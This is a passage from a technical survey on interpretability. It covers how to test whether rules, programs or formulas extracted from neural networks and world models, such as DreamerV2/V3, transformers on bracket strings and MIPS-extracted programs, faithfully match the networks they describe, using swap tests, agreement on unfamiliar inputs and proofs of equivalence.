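How much a prediction depends on the continuous path is measurable. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a score for image classifiers that predict a label from named concepts and an additional unnamed "sidechannel". They keep the concepts, replace the sidechannel with a value that does not depend on the image, and count how often the label stays the same:

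$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big].$$

Here $y_x$ is the normal prediction for image $x$, and $\bar y_x$ is the prediction after the replacement. A score of 1 means the sidechannel never changes the answer.

To run the test on a world model such as DreamerV2, the tester would take $h_t$, $z_t$ and an action from one moment of a recording and compute the most probable next codes. The tester would then replace $h_t$ with the $h$ from another moment, keep $z_t$ and the action, and compute the codes again. Comparing the most probable codes instead of samples avoids counting random variation as an effect of $h$. The swap has to come before the recurrent update, because the network that predicts the codes takes only $h_{t+1}$ as input, and replacing that would replace the whole prediction. The tester can also decode both predictions and compare the ball's position,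 in case $h$ affects the picture without affecting the codes.

The result depends on where the replacement comes from. If it comes from a random moment, the score shows whether the network relies on the path at all. If it comes from a moment with the same codes, the score shows whether the path holds anything that the codes lack. The two ball networks show the difference:

| Network | Replacement from a random state | Replacement from a moment with the same codes |
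|---|---|---|
| Heading in both a code and the vector, only the vector used | 75% | 100% |
| Speed in the vector only, ball at (1, R) | 36% | 36% |

For the first network, the table gives equal weight to all eight states. Half of the random replacements reverse the heading, which changes the prediction in half of the states. A replacement with the same codes has the same heading, so it does not change the prediction. The second network's entries are based on the assumption that speeds have the same even spread everywhere. Two random speeds then give the same number of steps with probability $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.36$.

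The score from matched moments also limits how good a rule can be. If the network's predictions agree in a share $A$ of randomly drawn pairs with the same codes and action, then the best possible fidelity of a rule over those codes satisfies

$$A \le F^* \le \sqrt{A}.$$

At (1, R) this gives a range from 36% to 60%, and the true ceiling is 40%. An agreement of 99% would put the ceiling between 99% and 99.5%. This version needs no edits because it only compares the network's predictions at two real moments. A random replacement can combine codes and a recurrent state that never occur together, which may make the network behave in ways it never normally does.

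In DreamerV2, two moments will rarely share all 32 codes, so a tester could match only the codes that a rule uses and let everything else vary. The bound then applies to every rule that uses only those codes. In COSMOS, it would make sense to record the selected module separately from the predicted image. Replacing a blue circle's vector with that of the mislabelled cyan one should change the image, but if the symbols determine the choice of module as intended, it should rarely change the module.

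The experiments on classifiers give some reason to expect low scores. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. One cause is that the readable predictor is too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer can't compute this from the concepts alone, but it can if the sidechannel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The sidechannel then performs a calculation that the linear layer can't, without adding any information about the image. A world model with a very simple rule layer and a continuous path around it might likewise use the continuous path for calculations that the rule layer can't perform.

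Training can reduce this dependence. Debot and Marra added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the sidechannel. One linear model trained this way on photographs of celebrities relied mainly on concepts such as grey hair to judge whether a person was young. Its accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without the penalty. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, dropping the whole sidechannel at random during training. Either method would be harder to apply to Dreamer's $h$, because a single frame often doesn't show an object's speed, so a model without $h$ would have to fit all such information into its codes.

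A probe cannot replace the swap, because a model may not use a source of information even when it could. Vakalis trained models on an environment with a hidden parameter that they could infer either from single frames or from how the environment responded to actions over time. When both sources were available, the trained state carried the version inferred from single frames, even in a setting where losing the other source would have raised the training loss more. When Vakalis removed the single-frame source during training, a probe recovered the parameter from the other source with an $R^2$ of 0.90, which shows that the models could use it.

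The outcome can also differ between training runs of the same model. In a borderline case, Vakalis repeated the training 20 times with the same architecture, data and schedule. In only 9 of those runs did the state carry the information from responses over time clearly enough to pass the probe's threshold. The result of a swap test on one trained network may therefore be wrong for another trained in the same way.

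## Direct tests: agreement on unfamiliar inputs and proofs of equivalence

Testing how well a particular rule matches the network requires running both on the same inputs and comparing the results, or proving that they always agree. A comparison is most informative on inputs unlike those used to derive the rule. Swapping Dreamer's recurrent state can reveal a limit on how well any rule over the codes could match the network, but it doesn't measure how well a particular rule does.

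Most research on such comparisons concerns networks other than world models. The studies of brackets, program extraction and proof described here used transformers, recurrent networks and small logical circuits, so their results apply to world models only by analogy. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested world models, but it compared each model's predictions with its own later states and extracted no rules.

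### Brackets nested deeper than in training

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. Each model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. They scored the models on predicting closing brackets whose partners were at least ten places back, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

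The trained networks appear to do this in two steps. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position, and the second looks back for the latest bracket at the current depth. For this search, each position has a query vector, which represents what it is looking for, and a key vector, which other positions' queries can match. The team simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Clustering sorts the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings into groups, then replaces every query or key with the centre of the nearest group.
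- Projection keeps only the few directions in which those queries and keys vary most.
- One-hot attention keeps the vectors but puts all the attention on the best match, where the original spreads it over several positions.

The rest of the network ran as before, and the team counted how often the final prediction stayed the same. With projection onto four of the 32 dimensions, agreement was nearly 100% on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. It was considerably lower on new patterns, although the original network handled almost all of those correctly. Clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new patterns.

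The simplified model, which used one-hot attention, closely matched the original model on new patterns. The two diverged on strings nested more deeply than the ten levels seen in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often.

A researcher who studied only the projected network would expect the original to fail on new patterns, while one who studied the one-hot version would expect it to handle deep nesting better than it does. Both would be wrong, and both errors reduce fidelity equally. If a network is right 75% of the time and its simplification 80%, the two must disagree on at least 5% of cases. The textbook rules for the sticking ball were unfaithful because they, too, were more accurate than the network.

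Friedman and colleagues traced some of the failures to lost detail. The simplified vectors preserved whether the depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar strings, but represented the exact depth less precisely. Fitting the clusters to deeper strings might help, since a query at depth 13 is currently assigned to a cluster formed from depths up to 10. But whatever data they use, these methods may drop a feature that matters a lot for unfamiliar inputs if it accounts for little of the variation in the vectors.

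Clustering is the closest of the three to rules over a codebook, because it also replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The result can be read as a set of cases. In one analysis with 16 clusters, queries from a given depth were mostly nearest to keys from the same depth, which amounts to a rule that each bracket looks for another at its own depth.

The analogy doesn't fully hold for IRIS, because its transformer never receives the unrounded vectors, so the lookup is part of the network and not an approximation to it. The bracket results apply more directly to codes that researchers add to a finished network, such as Liu's symbols for V-JEPA 2, and to any step that merges codes, as Dedieu and colleagues did when they drew their maps.

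The gap also appeared in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of Java functions. The team simplified one attention head at a time, and agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One head seemed to copy words from earlier in the function. Cutting its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

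These figures include only characters that the original network predicted correctly, and agreement was lower on the ones it got wrong. This is discouraging for rule extraction, because a faithful rule has to differ from an accurate one only where the network is wrong. The experiments also simplified only one component at a time, whereas rules for a world model would replace the whole transition function. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would widen the gaps.

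Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a related test on sparse autoencoders and similar readable stand-ins for single layers of larger language models. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, they compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording the input in a way chosen to change those features. Replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap equivalent to about 11 of the 20 features, and rephrasing the whole sentence left fewer than five.

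This measures fidelity imperfectly, because the model's computation may also have changed. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

### Programs from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, replaced entire networks with Python programs. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which update a memory vector $h$ with each input and compute the output from it:

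$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with 100% accuracy on test data.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form, for example by rounding those within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the memory vectors that occur into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate which label follows which for every input, and which output each label gives.
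5. Search for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and put them into a Python loop.

On the task of adding two binary numbers, the memory vectors formed four tight clusters. MIPS labelled each cluster with two bits, the output digit and the carry, and the resulting program is ordinary column addition.

A physics task comes closer to a world model. Each input $x$ is an upward push on a body that gravity pulls down with a force of 1, and the network has to output the body's height. The extracted program keeps two numbers, which start at $a = 72$ and $b = 513$. At each step it computes

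$$a' = a - x + 1, \qquad b' = b - a + x + 71,$$

and outputs $b' - 513$. Neither variable has an obvious meaning, but $72 - a$ turns out to be the velocity and $b - 513$ the height. The program is short and correct, and a reader still has to do some grounding.

MIPS chooses bit labels by trying every assignment and keeping the one that gives the shortest program. The shortest rules do not always use the most natural variables, as the recoded ball showed.

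The recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. Some failures came from noise that put a few wrong entries in the tables. Others came from networks that stored information in continuous values, for example when tracking which digit had been most frequent so far.

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program always gave the correct answer. The network had also reached 100% accuracy on test data, so the program should agree with it on similar data, as any correct program would. The benchmark's lists have only 10 or 20 elements. On much longer lists, small errors could build up in the network's memory vector while the program stayed correct. The program would then be another example of a description that generalises better than its network.

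One program does show traces of the network behind it. The task is to output 1 when two input bits are both 1, which requires no memory. But the program keeps two memory bits and updates one of them differently when both inputs are 0, which has no effect on the output. A programmer would have no reason to include that step, so it probably reflects how the network happened to store its state. Such details are some of the better evidence that the program came from the network's mechanism, but an accuracy score doesn't measure them.

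The team also used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the addition program adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still give a different answer for some pairs.

### A transformer designed to be read

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the network to make extraction easier. Their Discrete Transformer stores separate numbers in a growing list, whereas an ordinary transformer adds everything into one vector. Each attention head copies a number from one position in the sequence. Several very small networks each read two numbers from the list and append one result. The output is a weighted sum of the list.

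A softmax selects which numbers each part takes as input. During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, and the Gumbel-Softmax is gradually replaced by a variant that can give an option exactly zero weight. By the end, the selections are effectively hard, but the selected numbers are still real-valued.

The team then reads the network part by part. For an attention head, it uses recorded data to test whether the head copies from a fixed number of places back or copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For a small network, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. It then works backwards from the output, dropping variables with very small weights, and assembles the pieces into Python code.

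The wiring can be read directly, but the functions are fitted to samples, so the program is less exact than Latplan's compiled effects. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They aim for a compact program that captures the learned algorithm, and they contrast this with an earlier design, Transformer Programs, which translates each step of the computation faithfully.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, accuracy was 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for division by three and 0.02 for motion in a magnetic field. MIPS reached 1.00 on 21 of the same 24 tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillation, which are outside MIPS's scope.

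The paper reports a numerical error for each program as "extraction fidelity", but this error probably measures the program's distance from the correct answers, not from the network's outputs. In one test, the network had to compute whether the last two bits differed with all its attention heads removed, so it could not see the previous bit. The listed error is 0.5, the same as always answering 0.5 when the correct answers are 0 and 1. If the error were measured against the network's outputs, a perfect copy of that network would have an error of zero.

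Better evidence of faithfulness comes from a change to the architecture. To find the larger of two successive numbers, the standard version used one of its small networks to compute

$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

When the team removed the small networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number, and the extracted program changed to match. Rules fitted only to the task's inputs and outputs could not have distinguished the two networks. The extraction therefore recovers something about the mechanism, at least in networks built to be easy to read.

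### A formula proved equal to a circuit

Tests on sampled inputs can always miss a case where the network and the extracted rules disagree. One way to avoid this is to restrict the network so that its weights can be translated exactly into symbolic rules, as in Latplan's transition layer or the logic networks of *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Another is to train a less restricted network and then prove that it equals the extracted formula on every allowed input.

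Hara and Watanabe (2026) used the second approach in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, with small circuits that answer yes-or-no questions about families and graphs. One circuit determines whether a person has a father, and another whether a path of at most six arrows leads from one point to another. Each circuit combines a small neural network with built-in operations, such as checking whether any object meets a condition. They trained the circuits on families or graphs of 10 to 40 objects.

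The first part of the proof shows that the circuit gives the same answer as a formula extracted from it, for every family or graph in a stated domain. The second part shows that the formula is equivalent to the correct definition. In the terms used for world models, the first part proves fidelity and the second proves accuracy.

The "has a father" circuit shows how a finite calculation can cover families of any size. Its built-in operation checks every person in the family and returns 0 if none is the father and about 0.482 if one is. The rest of the circuit therefore has only two cases to handle. A program tracks the lowest and highest values that each quantity could take, always rounding outwards so that the true value stays inside the range:

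| Case | Range of the final score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No father | −8.4355 to −8.4354 | No |
| A father | 15.3924 to 15.3925 | Yes |

A negative score means "no", so the sign is certain in both cases. The extracted formula is "some person is the father of x", and it matches the circuit for every finite family in the domain. The domain excludes impossible families, such as those in which someone is their own ancestor.

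The full proof succeeded for 96 of 140 circuits, which came from ten training runs on each of 14 questions. Of the other 44, 18 had a confirmed counterexample to the correct definition, and 26 passed the first part of the proof but had formulas too complicated for the second. At least 122 circuits therefore have a formula that provably describes them, whether or not that formula answers the question correctly.

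Two of those 26 circuits were supposed to detect points with a particular number of outgoing arrows, and both had made no errors on the validation or test data. But their formulas also required at least one point somewhere in the graph to be a colour other than red. The circuits would therefore give the wrong answer on an all-red graph, which random colouring presumably almost never produced. The tests missed this fault, but it was visible in the formulas because they were faithful to the circuits. Correcting the formulas to match the task would have hidden it.

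Test data can make a network look better than it is. The circuits for paths of up to six arrows gave correct answers 97.56% of the time overall, but only 2 of the 10 circuits passed the full proof, and the other eight had counterexamples. In the largest test graphs, with 500 points, every recorded answer was "yes", so a circuit that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

A proof doesn't guarantee a readable rule. The first formula for "adjacent to a red point" was 355,428 characters long before automatic simplification reduced it to a short statement. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, which could change an answer when a score is very close to zero. Hara and Watanabe don't resolve this problem. They also designed the circuits to be suitable for proof, with at most 12 hidden units and hard yes-or-no states between steps.

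### What a proof would need for images

The inputs to these circuits are already symbols in a list of who is whose father, and the formula uses the same words. For a world model that receives images, a proof could treat the transition model and the encoder separately.

The transition model is the easier part if it takes only discrete codes and an action, because its inputs then form a finite set. If the model is small enough, a computer can check every input, as with the 32 possible inputs to DeepSym's stacking decoder. IRIS has far too many possible code grids for that, even without counting the earlier frames that its transformer also takes as input. A proof for IRIS would need to bound many combinations of codes at once, as the range calculation does for families. It would also have to specify which combinations it covers, since the encoder may never produce most of them.

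Such a proof would still cover only the codes. Proving a rule about a ball in cell 3 also requires proving that the encoder produces the right codes for every image of a ball in cell 3, which requires a definition of those images. For an Atari game, the program that draws the screen could supply one, but photographs have no comparable definition. A prover could allow every pixel to vary slightly around a given photograph, though this would cover only nearly identical images and not the same object from another angle.

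Ladner and Althoff show that current methods are far from handling a large network. They calculated an upper bound on the greatest difference between a layer of a language model and its readable stand-in over a continuous region of inputs, then searched for inputs that produce large differences to get a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds grew in later layers, so the stand-ins really were less faithful there.

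Taking the upper bound into account when training GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder reduced that bound by about 90%. Even then, the bound guaranteed a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Each layer's input region also had to be constructed separately, because following one set of inputs through the whole model was too demanding.

### When a world model drifts from its own later states

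Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it matches its environment, which is different from a rule matching its network. Their measure is still relevant to rules because it compares two sequences of internal states in the same model:

1. Encode the first observation of a recorded episode.
2. Run the transition model for $H$ steps with the recorded actions and no further observations.
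3. Give the model the real observations up to step $H$ and take the state it infers.
4. Compute the $R^2$ between the predicted and inferred states over 1,000 episodes.

They call the result latent rollout consistency. A score of 100% means that the model predicts exactly the states it later infers. They tested DreamerV3 and two models with continuous latents, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks with known physics. These are the scores for CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright:

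| Model | True physical state as input, 10 steps | The same, 30 steps | Images as input, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That seems too strong for LeWM, which solved CartPole with almost perfect consistency when given the true state as input. The conclusion is better supported for models given images. TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images, but its score fell sharply when the researchers removed its learned reward, value and policy networks and planned with the transition model alone. As in the *Pong* experiments, an agent's success did not reliably indicate how good its world model was.

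Part of the problem is that a single image doesn't show velocity. Giving the models the true velocities at the start of a rollout raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's score fell to 37.9%, perhaps because the velocities reached the part of the model that infers states from observations but not the part that predicts states.

The form of the input also matters. In another experiment, the researchers passed the true state through scrambling functions that lost no information. LeWM still solved CartPole with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or more. The scrambled ball codes caused no errors because that example assumed a network that had already learned them. Here, LeWM had difficulty learning from the scrambled state, which is a reason not to expect training alone to recover the natural variables of a scene.

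Because predicted and inferred states differ, it matters which of them the extracted rules describe. The maps of Dedieu and colleagues and the operators of STRIPS-WM came from the codes of real observations, which correspond to the inferred states. If a model's rollouts soon leave those states, chaining such rules together may predict the environment but not the model's rollouts. Rules fitted to the model's one-step predictions may fail for a different reason: after several steps, the model may reach states unlike any in the data used to fit them, much as deeper brackets fell outside the clusters.

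Not all drift would make a rule unfaithful. Consistency collapsed over a rollout even when planning used a simulator with exact transitions but slightly wrong starting states. A rule that starts from the same wrong state as the network could drift with it and match it at every step.

For DreamerV3, the study compares the continuous recurrent state together with the class probabilities, averaged over 500 random rollouts. It does not measure how often the discrete codes disagree, and that rate can't be calculated from these scores. The tasks are also deterministic and physically simple.

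The same procedure would work for codes with one addition. From each starting point, a tester would record the codes inferred from the real images, the codes in the network's own rollout, and the codes produced by applying the rules repeatedly, then compare each pair at every step. For the network whose ball sticks at the wall, the textbook rules would continue to match the inferred codes after the network's rollout had diverged from both.
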